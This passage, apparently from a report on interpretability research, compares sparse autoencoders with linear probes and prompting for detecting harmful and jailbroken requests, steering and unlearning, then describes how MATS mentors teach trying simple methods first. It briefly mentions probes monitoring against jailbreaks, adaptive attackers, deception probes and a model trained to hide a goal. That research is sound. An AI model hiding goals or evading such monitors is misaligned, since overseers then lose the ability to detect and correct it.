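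Long inputs may still be a problem. Anthropic cut the conversations in its fixed set of attacks to 20,000 tokens, far shorter than the prompts on which DeepMind's plain probe failed. Kramár and colleagues also warn that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

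## How sparse autoencoders lost to linear probes and prompting

Before Google used linear probes to monitor Gemini, its interpretability team had expected sparse autoencoders (SAEs), a more elaborate method, to do better on unfamiliar requests. The team spent much of 2024 trying to improve SAEs. But when it compared the two methods at detecting harmful requests, the probes did clearly better, and in March 2025 the team announced that it was cutting back its SAE research. Other researchers had meanwhile found that SAEs did worse than simpler methods at many other classification tasks, at steering, and in some respects at removing dangerous knowledge from models.

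### What researchers hoped for and what they measured

Interest in SAEs grew quickly after October 2023, when Anthropic researchers published promising results with them. One of the DeepMind researchers later described very ambitious initial hopes that SAEs would find concepts nobody had thought to look for, represent each one crisply, and ideally break a model's activations down completely. Marks came to think that many people had seen SAEs as a step towards "enumerative safety", a plan that relies on an exhaustive and accurate account of what a model computes.

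To check whether an SAE had found a model's concepts, researchers would have needed a list of those concepts, and no such list exists. They measured the reconstruction error instead, along with the average number of latents active on a token, called L0:

L0 = p₁ + p₂ + … + p_M

Here M is the number of latents and pᵢ is the share of tokens on which latent i is active. A new design counted as an improvement if it had lower error at the same L0.

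This comparison shows which SAE compresses activations better, but not whether either is useful. An SAE with no error and a low L0 would be excellent, but training one was unrealistic, and nobody knew how much error was acceptable. L0 also doesn't distinguish ten latents that are each active on 1% of tokens from one latent active on 10%, although Smith and colleagues report that latents active on many tokens often seem uninterpretable.

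Researchers also had language models describe each latent and test the descriptions, but the average score can mislead too. Smith and colleagues imagine an SAE in which a small share of the latents reconstruct the model's activations and each of the others detects one particular pair of words. If 3,584 of such an SAE's 131,000 latents reconstructed Gemma 2 9B's activations, the other 97% or so would be easy to interpret but would explain almost nothing about the model.

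In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested whether better scores on the usual measures had made SAEs more useful. They trained probes on the latents of eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. The newer designs did slightly better with ample training data, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Detecting harm behind a jailbreak

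Smith and colleagues wanted a task with a measurable result that people outside interpretability cared about. They reasoned that if SAEs would eventually help with ambitious goals, such as detecting deception, they should already enable something that was hard to do without them. Ideally, SAEs would beat a simple baseline, but coming close in a different way would also have been encouraging.

They chose to detect harmful intent in requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They labeled each request by its intent, regardless of whether the model refused it, so a successful jailbreak still counted as harmful. The most important test used out-of-distribution (OOD) data, which differ in kind from the training data.

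| | Training data | OOD test data |
|---|---|---|
| Number of examples | 4,046, plus 1,014 for validation | 3,850 |
| Sources | Harmful requests from HarmBench, harmless ones from Alpaca | Harmful requests from AdvBench, requests that only sound toxic, internal chat data |
| Jailbreaks | Three role-playing prompts and an adversarial suffix | Two different jailbreak prompts |
| Ways to make a harmful text harmless | Ask how many words it contains, or tell the model to ignore it | Ask the model to repeat it in capitals, or to list synonyms |

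The team expected an ordinary linear probe to do at least as well on familiar requests. Such a probe is called dense because it can use every activation. This also lets it learn spurious correlations, which are patterns that hold in the training data but not elsewhere. For example, if most harmful training requests happened to end in a bracket, a dense probe might partly learn to detect brackets.

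A sparse probe can use only a few SAE latents. The team assumed that harmful intent was a fairly simple combination of concepts such as danger and violence, and that the SAE had latents for those concepts. A sparse probe would then rely on the relevant latents and ignore the brackets, so it might do better on out-of-distribution requests.

The opposite happened. The researchers measured each probe by its AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random harmful request above a random harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. At layer 20, the dense probe reached 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the out-of-distribution data.

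Probes with a single latent couldn't fit the training data. The researchers then tried 2 to 50 latents. Five or more closed most of the gap, and with about 20 the probe could fit the training set and classify new requests of the same kind. But these probes were distinctly worse than the dense probe on out-of-distribution requests, where the researchers had hoped they would do better.

Smith and colleagues also trained dense probes on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation. This lowered the score by at most 0.0024 on familiar requests, but on out-of-distribution requests by 0.048 with the original SAEs and 0.039 with improved ones. The SAEs evidently discarded information that mattered mainly for unfamiliar requests.

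The dense probe was nearly perfect, so an SAE probe could at best have tied with it. The experiment could show that SAEs were worse, but only a harder task could have shown that they were better.

### How fair was the test?

The chat-model SAEs in Gemma Scope had been trained on ordinary pretraining text formatted as user prompts, so they might have missed concepts specific to conversations. To give SAEs a good chance, the researchers trained new ones on chat data and fine-tuned the old ones. In some versions, they reset some latents or added the probe's own prompts to the training data. Chat data closed about half the gap between single-latent and dense probes, but the variations made no significant difference.

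The DeepMind researchers also tried two ways of choosing latents and several ways of reading them. Anthropic researchers had found that taking each latent's highest value across the prompt helped SAEs detect misuse of biology. The same method helped only slightly in the DeepMind experiment, perhaps because Gemma had already gathered the relevant information at the end of the user's message.

But the final scores understate how much the SAEs contributed, because the SAEs also helped the team clean the data. In an early version, only the harmless requests contained questions. The researchers noticed this because one of the best latents for telling the two groups apart responded to question marks. They removed this difference and several others, which they doubt they would have found with linear probes alone. If the flaws had stayed in, the dense probe might have learned them and done worse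 on OOD data.

The team wasn't sure why its prediction failed. Harmful intent may be too complicated or subjective to express as a combination of a few concepts, though that would make the dense probe's success surprising. The SAE may have learned the right concepts badly or missed some, which better training might fix. Or it may have represented spurious patterns just as well as real ones, in which case a sparse probe would be no more likely to rely on the real ones. The researchers were no longer confident that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on OOD data.

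### More than a hundred other tasks

SAEs might simply have been bad at detecting harmful intent. Kantamneni and colleagues, with Nanda as senior author, trained probes for 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as judging whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether one sentence logically followed from another. They mostly used the last token's activations at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and repeated the core experiments on Llama 3.1 8B. Their SAE probes used 16 or 128 latents.

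They tested whether SAE probes would help someone who already had five standard kinds of classifier, including linear probes and small neural networks. For each task, they picked the method with the best validation score and measured it on separate test data, both with and without SAE probes among the options. They called this comparison the "quiver of arrows" test.

The procedure prevents a mistake that the two lead researchers, Kantamneni and Engels, had made earlier. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they recall being excited that SAEs won on some very noisy datasets. But they had picked the winner by test score, which nobody has when choosing a detector. When they used validation scores instead, they could no longer reliably tell which method would do better.

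With ample, balanced data, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. The researchers expected little from SAEs here, so they made the tasks harder by cutting the training set to as few as two examples, making one answer much rarer than the other, or flipping up to half the labels. SAEs did not meaningfully improve the average score at any level of difficulty.

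They also changed the test data for eight tasks, for instance by translating the text, and SAE probes often did worse than linear probes. One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A single latent did this almost perfectly in English, with a score of 0.99, but scored only 0.64 in French. It was most active on the English phrase and didn't activate on the French one. Someone reading only English examples would have concluded that it represented living rooms.

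The choice of baseline strongly affected the results when probes could use a whole text instead of only its last token. Taking each latent's highest value across the text raised the SAE probes' win rate from 2.2% to 19.6% on 60 of the datasets, but the baseline linear probes still used only the last token. When the researchers added attention probes, which use the whole text, to the baselines, the SAE win rate dropped to 8.7%. The earlier Anthropic result in favour of SAEs also used a baseline with a weak method of combining tokens, and it came from a single dataset.

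Kantamneni and Engels say that they had wanted SAEs to win, but that the gains from SAEs repeatedly disappeared once they looked hard for a strong baseline. Reporting a baseline may not be enough to reveal this problem, because a weak baseline can make an elaborate method look good.

A commenter on their post doubted that even an ideal SAE would have passed, because the researchers used the same layer for every task, and the model might represent a particular concept clearly only at another layer. A dense probe can make up for this by combining many weakly related activations, but a sparse probe can't. Someone who had worked on the same question replied that this was a fair point but would probably make little difference. They also granted that the results matter little to someone who only wants SAEs for discovering unknown concepts.

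### Prompting wins at steering

In January 2025, Wu and colleagues compared ways of getting a model to include a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in its answers. They used 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. The concepts came from published descriptions of SAE latents, so each supposedly had a matching latent. For methods that learn from examples, they used a language model to help write 144 training texts per concept.

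A second language model rated each steered answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept (c), followed the user's instruction (i) and was fluent (f). The overall score was the harmonic mean:

s = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and an answer with any rating of 0 scores 0. This scoring penalises methods that force a concept into every sentence and neglect the instruction. The researchers also tested how well most of the methods could detect each concept in a text.

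| Method | Steering score, 0 to 2 | Detection, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Full fine-tuning (2B model, 20 concepts per layer) | 0.676 | – |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1, the researchers' own method | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE latent chosen using the training texts | 0.157 | 0.917 |
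| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Counting words | – | 0.914 |

Prompting was clearly the best way to steer. Its average score rose from about 0.71 on the smaller model to 1.07 on the larger one, while the SAEs' scores stayed between 0.14 and 0.19. Prompting had an advantage because developers train chat models to follow instructions, but researchers who want to change a model's answers can use that training too.

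Linear probes were among the best detectors, but steering with a probe's direction worked even worse than steering with an SAE latent. A direction can separate two groups of texts even if the model doesn't use that direction to write them. The difference between the groups' average activations, which takes only a subtraction to compute, did well at detection and beat SAEs at steering.

Much of the SAEs' poor detection score came from bad descriptions. When Wu and colleagues ignored the descriptions and used the training texts to choose a latent, detection improved from 0.695 to 0.917. But counting words did about as well, so the synthetic texts were not a demanding test of whether a latent represents a concept. For the 2B model, they also had to use SAEs trained on the base version instead of the chat version, which may have lowered the SAEs' scores.

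A result from May 2026 partly restores the SAEs' reputation. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen labelled latents with the tags, such as "baseball", that users give their posts on eleven Stack Exchange forums. They scored how closely each latent's activity matched each tag, filtered out latents that seemed unlikely to affect the model's output, and kept the 50 best matches. They tuned the steering strength separately for each match. On several forums, the SAEs steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA had in the original benchmark, though not as well as prompting.

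The SAE and LoRA scores are not directly comparable, because the LoRA score came from 500 concepts per layer that Wu and colleagues had sampled, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the latents with the clearest labels. Simpler labels probably made the task easier too, since the prompting score also rose. Jørgensen and Hansen show that some SAE latents can steer well, and that poor labels explain part of the earlier failure. But someone who needs a particular concept may not find it among the 50, while they could name almost any concept in a prompt.

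### Removing dangerous knowledge

Unlearning means trying to remove particular knowledge from a model while keeping the rest. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to use SAEs to remove knowledge relevant to biological weapons from two small Gemma models. They compared this approach with RMU, a method that fine-tunes a model to disrupt its activations on dangerous texts and preserve them on ordinary ones.

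Their test had 1,273 multiple-choice questions. The older model answered 44% correctly, but guessing would give 25%. To be sure the model knew the answers, the researchers kept only the 172 questions it got right in all 24 possible orders of the four options.

They looked for latents that were often active on dangerous biology texts and rarely on Wikipedia. Setting such a latent to zero had no effect, so they set it to a negative value whenever it became active. One such latent responded to text about evolution and natural selection. When they set it to about −20, the model confidently switched from the right answer to a wrong one on a question about antibiotic resistance in bats, while its predictions on ordinary text barely changed.

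This became harder with several latents at once. On the newer model, SAEs could remove about as much knowledge as RMU, but they did more damage to unrelated knowledge in subjects such as history and geography. However, they disturbed the model's predictions on general web text less than RMU, the simpler method, did. Farrell and colleagues concluded that unlearning with SAEs would have to improve a lot to succeed.

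After RMU training, the older model chose option A for 62% of the questions, up from 25%, so it may partly have learned to favor that option instead of losing knowledge. The SAE method leaves the weights unchanged, so it doesn't delete any knowledge and could help only where users can't switch it off.

Researchers have continued to look for better versions. The title of *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) contradicts the negative verdict, and *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) and *Neuralyzing the Trace* (2026) followed.

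### Why DeepMind cut back its SAE research

The DeepMind team says its own experiment alone would not have changed its plans. It also considered the parallel results on probing, steering and unlearning, and a finding by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, that linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deception. The few successes against proper baselines mostly involved narrow or simple concepts, such as stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for searching text.

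Meanwhile, researchers had found more flaws in SAEs themselves. Some concepts had no latent, and some latents did not respond to many examples of their supposed concept. In feature absorption, a general latent stays inactive when a more specific one covers the case, so a latent for words beginning with S might not respond to "snake". The team doubted that researchers could fix all of these problems.

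Smith and colleagues thought that the field's large investment in SAEs made most sense if SAEs were going to transform interpretability. They argued that if SAEs were such a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks where they beat baselines. The team therefore deprioritized basic SAE research, at least for a while, and turned to other topics, such as comparing models and studying models that reason at length.

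The team did not claim that SAEs were useless or that everyone should stop working on them. It said it might return to them if researchers made progress on their main flaws. It wanted researchers to spend less time on the trade-off between error and sparsity, and more on finding out why SAEs fail at useful tasks. It also welcomed training methods that used less compute, even if they made SAEs slightly worse.

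By December 2025 the team was more critical of how it had spent 2024, writing that it had made significant tactical errors and would have progressed much faster by measuring SAEs on proxy tasks instead of reconstruction and sparsity. It felt that in the first six months after Anthropic's 2023 results it had learned little about whether SAEs could make any activation interpretable, although it had found designs with lower error and shown that the method still worked on very large models.

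Although nobody can go back to 2024 to check, an early test would probably have given a similar answer if, as the comparison of eight SAE designs suggests, the oldest design does nearly as well at probing as the newest. The test would have been relatively quick, since it needed a few thousand labelled prompts, a linear probe and an SAE that already worked reasonably well. However, researchers might have blamed an early failure on immature SAEs and carried on. It took several negative results with good SAEs to persuade the DeepMind team.

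Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thanked Nanda for admitting the change openly, but wrote that "this outcome was entirely foreseeable" and blamed the community's habit of deferring to admired researchers. He had doubted mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how networks compute their answers, for years, and had left it out of his 2021 list of problems in machine-learning safety. His record supports the claim that scepticism was possible at the time. But doubting a whole field isn't the same as predicting which tasks SAEs would do worse on, and the DeepMind team's more specific prediction made a decisive test possible.

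### What a lost comparison counts against

Marks agreed that the experiments were valuable but disagreed about what they had tested. In his view, the DeepMind experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. Even if an SAE broke activations down perfectly into concepts people understand, he wrote, sparse probes on its latents might not generalise much better than dense ones.

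Marks also distinguished two lessons from a strong baseline. When a simple method matches a seemingly impressive SAE result, that result becomes weaker evidence for SAEs. The match also suggests that interpretability has an advantage on fewer tasks than people thought. How much weight each lesson deserves depends on the baseline. A linear probe that also finds the flaws in a dataset is another interpretability method, so its success weakens the case for SAEs in particular. But if a probe merely classifies requests and nobody studies its direction, he doesn't count it as interpretability, so an SAE's loss to it is evidence against interpretability as a whole.

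He also blamed the choice of tasks. A researcher with thousands of labelled harmful requests can train a probe directly, so the probe's success isn't surprising. Marks expects interpretability to be most useful when nobody has data that isolate the unwanted behaviour. For example, a system that predicts people's jobs from their biographies might rely on gender. A researcher without labelled examples of gender could look for the latents that represent it and remove them. Marks and his colleagues had tried this with a method called SHIFT, although deleting gendered words later turned out to work well on the same task. He would consider a test fair if it let people use their understanding of latents to decide which to keep or remove, instead of only limiting how many a probe can use.

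Another commenter noted that the experimenters started with a human concept of harm, but the model may use a slightly different one. An SAE that found the model's concept would lose to a probe trained on the human labels, even though the SAE described the model better. The commenter suggested predicting the model's own behaviour instead, such as whether it would refuse a request after reading only part of it.

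One of the DeepMind researchers replied to Marks that no single experiment had changed the team's mind, and that its members disagreed about how much this one should count. But the researcher argued that if the case for SAEs is practical, they should help with tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. The researcher would have accepted a slightly lower score, but thought the large gap suggested that the SAEs had failed to find the right concept, either because the model has no single concept of harmful intent or because the SAEs were poor.

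This answer addresses SAEs as a practical tool but doesn't refute Marks's point about what the experiment measured. The result is strong evidence against using SAEs to detect a known property when labels are available, but much weaker evidence about whether their latents match the model's concepts. Flaws in the SAEs themselves are more direct evidence on that question. Jørgensen and Hansen cite a 2026 paper by Paulo and Belrose reporting that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features, which would be surprising if each SAE were recovering a single true set of the model's concepts.

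Marks conceded that people who had hoped for a complete and accurate account of a model should now expect much less from SAEs. He had never relied on that hope himself, because he thinks that if interpretability is going to be useful, even vague and approximate interpretability should already help. The participants also disagreed about how often the data would be missing. Another participant asked whether Marks expected the problem to arise in practice, since a team could put the effort it would devote to interpretability into collecting better data.

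### Where SAEs still help

Both sides see SAEs as a way to generate hypotheses. The DeepMind team credits SAEs with revealing that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing, and with helping researchers uncover a goal that others had trained a model to hide. The team later advised using SAEs for discovery, but building a dataset once researchers have a clear thing to study.

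Finding flaws in data is the best-supported everyday use of sparse autoencoders. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that seemed to detect ungrammatical sentences but often disagreed with the labels in a well-known grammar dataset. They had three language models vote on 1,000 sentences, and the majority disagreed with the label for 25% of them. In another dataset, meant for telling AI-written text from human text, a punctuation latent led them to notice that the AI texts usually ended with a full stop and the human texts with a space.

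Linear probes eventually revealed both problems too. When the researchers ran the second dataset's probe over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text, it responded most strongly to punctuation. But they found the flaws with SAEs first, and more easily, because the public website Neuronpedia already has descriptions of the latents. They also expect their probe method to miss a spurious pattern that is only the second or third most important. The SAE can come from a different model than the one that will use the data, so a team could check a dataset with Gemma's SAEs before training a detector for a larger model.

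The DeepMind team has noted one partial exception to the negative results in classification. SAEs seemed better at detecting personal information in one comparison, but they did worse when the data were only in English. SAEs had no clear advantage at steering in Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

SAEs now have competition even in discovery. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave AI agents an investigation to carry out, SAEs did worse than a natural language autoencoder, a more elaborate method, and sometimes worse than plain text search.

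## How fellowships teach and enforce the norm

Many people first hear the simple-first norm from a mentor in a fellowship like MATS. Arthur Conmy and Josh Engels, who both worked on studies in which sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did badly, were once Neel Nanda's fellows there, and Conmy now mentors MATS fellows. MATS could enforce the norm through its application tests, training, written research plans, weekly meetings and final papers, but it leaves most of the enforcement to mentors.

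### Testing judgement before admission

For the cohort that starts in January 2027, MATS first asks applicants to write short essays and take a 20-minute reasoning test. Applicants for empirical research then take one or two standardised assessments of research taste and technical implementation. Those who pass apply to streams, each led by one or more mentors with a shared research agenda. The mentors often add interviews and work tests before they rank applicants.

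Research taste includes much of what the norm requires. In their review of the winter 2023–24 programme, Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues define it as good judgement about research direction, including which questions to investigate, which assumptions to test and when to drop a line of work. *My MATS 11.0 Application Experience*, by someone who joined an OpenAI stream in autumn 2026, describes the research taste test. The applicant had about an hour and a half to suggest hypotheses about a fictional AI scenario and decide which follow-ups to prioritise. Such a test can show whether someone recognises a good next experiment, but not whether they would run it before starting on something more exciting.

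*Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, an unsigned analysis of MATS's selection data, covers an earlier version of the test, which 393 applicants took for summer 2026. Of the applicants in the top grade, 47% were ranked by at least one stream, compared with 12% of those in the lowest ordinary grade. A ranked applicant had a 63% chance of having scored above an unranked one. A composite score based on the written application did about as well (62%), and the two scores were almost uncorrelated, so using both should help. The analysis shows that the test partly agrees with mentors' choices, but doesn't show whether it finds people who do better research.

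Later performance is hard to predict from an application. According to *MATS fellow selection* (2026), the overview of the same analysis, application data explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' evaluations of their fellows, depending on the cohort. A general coding test predicted who got in but not how mentors rated them afterwards. A programme that wants its fellows to try simple methods first will therefore probably have to teach them to.

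### What Nanda asks applicants to do

Nanda tests applicants by having them do research. For the winter 2026 cohort, he asked them to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice, plus up to two more hours writing a summary. He wanted a clear hypothesis, evidence for and against it, and an honest account of what the applicant had learned. He listed scepticism, pragmatism, clear writing, technical skill and good choices of problem among the qualities he values.

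He also told applicants that SAEs are useful, but that it is easy to waste effort on them when a simpler method would work as well or better, so they should try the obvious method first. In early 2025 he had already asked for projects that tried to beat methods from outside interpretability on a real task, in a reasonably fair comparison. He welcomed probes and steering vectors if the applicant could rigorously show that they were useful.

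The time limit enforces some of this advice. In 20 hours, an applicant can prompt a model, fit a probe and download a published SAE, but can't train a large SAE from scratch and then study it. Nanda also strongly recommends using language models for coding and writing, which lets an applicant try more methods in the same time. The applicant is still responsible for the quality of the result.

About 32 applicants go on to a paid, five-week online exploration phase. They spend the first three weeks part-time on reading, talks and projects lasting a few days, then work full-time in pairs on a research sprint. Nanda chooses about eight people for the 12-week research phase, mostly based on their sprint projects. He kept the five-week format for summer 2026, according to DMANET's *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025), an announcement on an academic mailing list. Rocket and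 colleagues report that he took 30 people into the training phase and 10 into the research phase in winter 2023–24.

The sprint gives a pair a strong reason to test an idea quickly. If they spend the first week building a tool that fails, they have only a week left to find another idea and write it up. Nobody has to tell them to start with a prompt, although a mentor can still judge whether they stopped too soon or compared their result with a weak baseline.

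Nanda reports that the median participant rates the five-week exploration phase as 1.5 to 2.5 times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done with the time. In an earlier cohort, he also helped eight to ten people who didn't reach the research phase write papers based on their sprints, and five found other mentors. The rating also reflects the talks, the collaborators and the chance of a place in the research phase, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the advice about simple methods. It depends, too, on each person's guess about how valuable the alternative would have been.

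Nanda's process picks different people than MATS's central screening does. *Did the special-advance pathways add value?*, another part of the selection analysis, follows 23 of his trainees through the summer 2026 applications. Of the 14 who failed the central screening, eight were still ranked by at least one stream, as were five of the nine who passed. The central score was therefore almost no help in predicting which trainees mentors would want, though the numbers are small and some of the rankings may have been Nanda's own.

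### Perez's daily updates and weekly slides

In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, Ethan Perez lists the criteria that his strongest collaborators tend to meet and gives each a rough weight. Getting ideas to work quickly gets 70%, made up of 45% for implementation speed and 25% for the ability to make things work. Choosing the project's direction gets 20%, and clear communication and other qualities such as teamwork get 5% each. His example of excellent speed is a collaborator who discusses an idea one day and reports the next day whether it worked.

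Speed alone doesn't make someone choose a simple method, but Perez's definition includes designing the smallest experiment that will test an idea. He also wants collaborators to suggest good next steps without waiting for the weekly meeting. He gives more weight to execution for junior researchers because he has usually chosen the project.

By default, Perez asks junior collaborators to post an update in the project's Slack channel after every full day of work, saying what they worked on last, what they will do next and what is slowing them down. He explains that this gives him more chances to notice when someone is spending time on the wrong thing. Otherwise he mostly has to wait for the weekly meeting.

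Suppose a fellow who wants to detect harmful requests writes that their next task is to collect activations for training an SAE. A mentor who reads this can ask how well a probe did. If the fellow hasn't fitted one, the mentor has caught the problem before the more demanding work begins. If they only talked at a meeting at the end of each week, an unnecessary task started on a random working day would continue for three days on average before the mentor heard about it.

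How much work an update saves depends on how soon the mentor reads it. Perez warns that he may take one to seven days to respond on Slack, so collaborators will still pursue some bad plans until the meeting. He therefore encourages them to tag him in messages and book extra calls.

For the weekly meeting, Perez asks for slides with plots or tables, specific questions and a ranked list of next steps. He points out that the others at the meeting know the project less well, so they can rank a list more easily than they can come up with one. The list also shows the mentor whether the fellow plans to try a complex method before a simpler one. If "train an SAE" is first and "try few-shot prompting" is fifth, the mentor can quickly swap them. A plot also makes a missing baseline obvious, because the chart has a bar for the new method and none for the baseline.

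The instruction to try simple methods first comes from Perez's six-step list, and he can see from the reports whether people follow it. The reporting rules don't require a baseline. He calls the rules defaults that anyone on a project can discuss, and he lets more experienced researchers work with weekly meetings and occasional messages.

A fellow at Astra, a programme run by the Berkeley research centre Constellation, commented under the guide that Perez's collaborators at Astra and MATS routinely book too few meetings with him and underestimate how much it helps to tell him more.

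MATS has also given some of this work to its own staff. In autumn 2023 it tried out weekly check-ins in which a research manager asked each of Perez's fellows about their project's progress, main bottlenecks and compute use, and whether they had feedback for Perez. The manager then sent Perez a report. According to Rocket and colleagues, Perez said these reports provided almost all of the value of his own one-to-one check-ins. MATS offered the service more widely the following winter, and the median fellow estimated getting 10% more done because of it.

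None of the four questions is about whether the fellow has tried something simpler. The fellow's answer about compute could still reveal an elaborate plan, and if the fellow names the same bottleneck three weeks in a row, the manager has a reason to ask about alternatives. But a manager who knows less about the research than the mentor may not know which one to suggest.

### Written requirements and mentors' habits

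In winter 2023–24, MATS required every fellow to submit a research plan halfway through the main programme, and ten former fellows graded the plans. According to Rocket and colleagues, each plan had to describe the AI risk that motivated the research, explain how the research could reduce that risk, and set out a specific project. These requirements did not include a comparison with a simpler method, though a fellow could include one in the project description.

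The plan also came rather late to prevent wasted effort. After five weeks, a fellow may already have built the elaborate method and can then use the plan to justify continuing with it. *Applying to MATS* describes a similar sequence for summer 2026, with a proposal or plan followed by a poster at the final symposium. It adds that fellows revise their plans as they go, with regular input from mentors and research managers.

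Mentors' instructions differ much more from one another. The streams in the table come from MATS's *Summer 2026*, which describes a cohort of 120 fellows and 100 mentors.

| Stream | What it says about methods | How fellows get a project |
|---|---|---|
| Neel Nanda | Use whatever suits the problem, including reading and editing the chain of thought | Through his exploration phase and sprint |
| Arthur Conmy | Work can include new techniques, benchmarks and comparisons with baselines | Conmy talks through ideas with them |
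| Megastream, a group of mentors from several organisations | Depends on the project | Researchers pitch projects, and fellows have about a week to try some |
| Defensive cybersecurity benchmarks | Fellows have considerable freedom over tactics | The mentors assign a direction |
| Agent foundations | Philosophy and mathematics | They agree on a topic by about the second week |

Conmy's description comes closest to a written expectation that fellows will run baselines. The megastream instead gives fellows time for quick tests before they commit to a project. These tests can show that an idea is unpromising, but fellows don't have to compare methods. The norm is of little use in the agent foundations stream, where a fellow may spend weeks working out which theorem is worth proving.

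Other programmes also pass on the advice through individual mentors and shared reading. LASR Labs has linked to Perez's guide in its calls for applications since 2025, which recommends the guide but doesn't make it a rule. SPAR, which offers part-time research projects, has its mentors describe their projects separately. One of these projects measures how much better people and AI systems identify harmful conversations together than either does alone, so it needs people alone and AI systems alone as baselines, whatever SPAR's own rules are.

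ARENA, a technical boot camp, comes earlier in a researcher's training. MATS recommends it to people who want to improve their engineering before applying, and Nanda includes its tutorials in a collection of files for applicants. The methods people practise there are likely to be the quickest for them to try later.

### A fellow's account of the ninth cohort

One fellow in MATS's ninth cohort, which ran from January to March 2026, has described working in Team Shard, a stream supervised by Alex Turner of Google DeepMind and Alex Cloud of Anthropic. The group spent about five of the 12 weeks looking for a project and running small experiments to find out which ideas were worth pursuing. The fellow thought that most other teams spent no more than two weeks on this.

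The fellow also tested many ideas without writing code, by typing prompts into a website that gives access to several companies' models. Perez's list starts the same way, but the fellow describes this as a convenient habit and doesn't say that a mentor required it.

Each Thursday, the fellow and a teammate had just under an hour to present slides, discuss the results with their mentors and plan the next week. The fellow found these meetings extremely useful but sometimes discouraging, because they could reveal that a full day's work could never have worked out. This is some evidence that regular meetings catch misdirected effort, though a weekly meeting can come too late to prevent a lost day.

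Some plans ended because of a conversation over dinner. The fellow says two promising ideas would have led to dead ends because other researchers were already working on them but hadn't yet published. Running a baseline wouldn't have revealed this. Asking around is even quicker than writing a prompt, but it is most useful to people who work in the same building as much of the field.

The fellow also learned to get results sooner by running more GPUs in parallel. Running 32 GPUs for half an hour uses the same 16 GPU-hours as running two for eight hours. Elaborate experiments finish faster this way, but they are no simpler. The fellow's attention then became the constraint. When coding agents ran four substantial experiments at once, all four had serious logical flaws, so the fellow went back to two.

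The MATS compute budget discouraged the most expensive methods. Fellows each got $1,000 a week, or $12,000 over the programme, and had to ask if they needed more. A few who used reinforcement learning spent over $40,000 in three months. The allowance has since grown to up to $16,000 a month for technical research, according to *MATS Winter 2027 applications are now open*, so mentors can rely less on the budget to make fellows try something cheaper first.

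### Twelve weeks to produce a paper

Fellows in a short programme have a reason to prefer quick methods even when an elaborate one would suit the problem better. A 12-week programme has 60 working days. Perez says that writing a paper usually takes two to four weeks or more, and longer for a first-time author. If a fellow sets aside four weeks for writing, 40 working days remain for research, or 30 in the ten-week programme that MATS introduced in *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*. Neither schedule leaves time for a method that takes 60 days, however promising it is.

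When fellows have to present their work in week twelve, they may try a prompt and a probe first only because time is short. The deadline also makes it tempting to accept an early success without checking it on fresh data. A fellow who finds in week nine that a good result came from a flaw in the dataset may have nothing to present three weeks later.

Competition for places and jobs gives fellows a reason not to try simple methods first. MATS selects about 4–7% of applicants and tells them that publications, blog posts and software can help show what they can do. In the selection analysis, publication record was the most consistent signal across cohorts. At the end of the winter 2023–24 programme, more than 60% of fellows still saw their publication record as an obstacle to a career in alignment. MATS also asked that cohort's mentors whether each fellow could produce a first-author paper at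 a top conference, and they said yes for 77% of fellows.

A new, named method may seem more likely to lead to such a paper than a probe anyone could have fitted. The applicant who joined the OpenAI stream advises others to emphasise originality, avoid obvious follow-ups and choose topics that few people will write about. That applicant regretted writing an essay for Anthropic about natural language autoencoders because the topic was so popular at the time. The advice is sensible for getting noticed, but it could lead someone to propose an elaborate method where a simple one would do.

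The pressure to be original is probably strongest before admission, because an applicant can propose a complicated method in an essay without building it. Once the programme starts, the lack of time favours simpler work. The pressure returns when fellows write their papers and have to decide how hard to look for a baseline that might beat their own method. Perez's criteria could add to it, since he says an ideal collaborator's method ends up better than all the others. But he also tells people to count any experiment they learn from as a win, even if the idea fails.

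Mentors can reduce the conflict by rewarding surprising results instead of complicated methods. Nanda says the ideal application teaches him something new, and a quick test can do that. Negative results can also make a paper, as they did in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, but those came from more than a hundred tasks. A fellow who finds that one probe beats one SAE on one task has saved some time but doesn't yet have much to publish.

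MATS lets fellows apply for an extension of 6 to 12 months, and says it has recently accepted about 80% of those who did. A fellow can therefore run quick tests during the main programme and leave an elaborate method for the extension, if the tests show that one is needed. But the fellow has to do well enough in the first 10 or 12 weeks to get the extension, and may worry that a series of simple experiments will look unimpressive. *Picking mentors for research programmes* advises people with this worry to take it as a good sign if a mentor suggests an easy project that teaches something useful, and not to dismiss the project as boring.

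## Time limits and project reviews in lab teams

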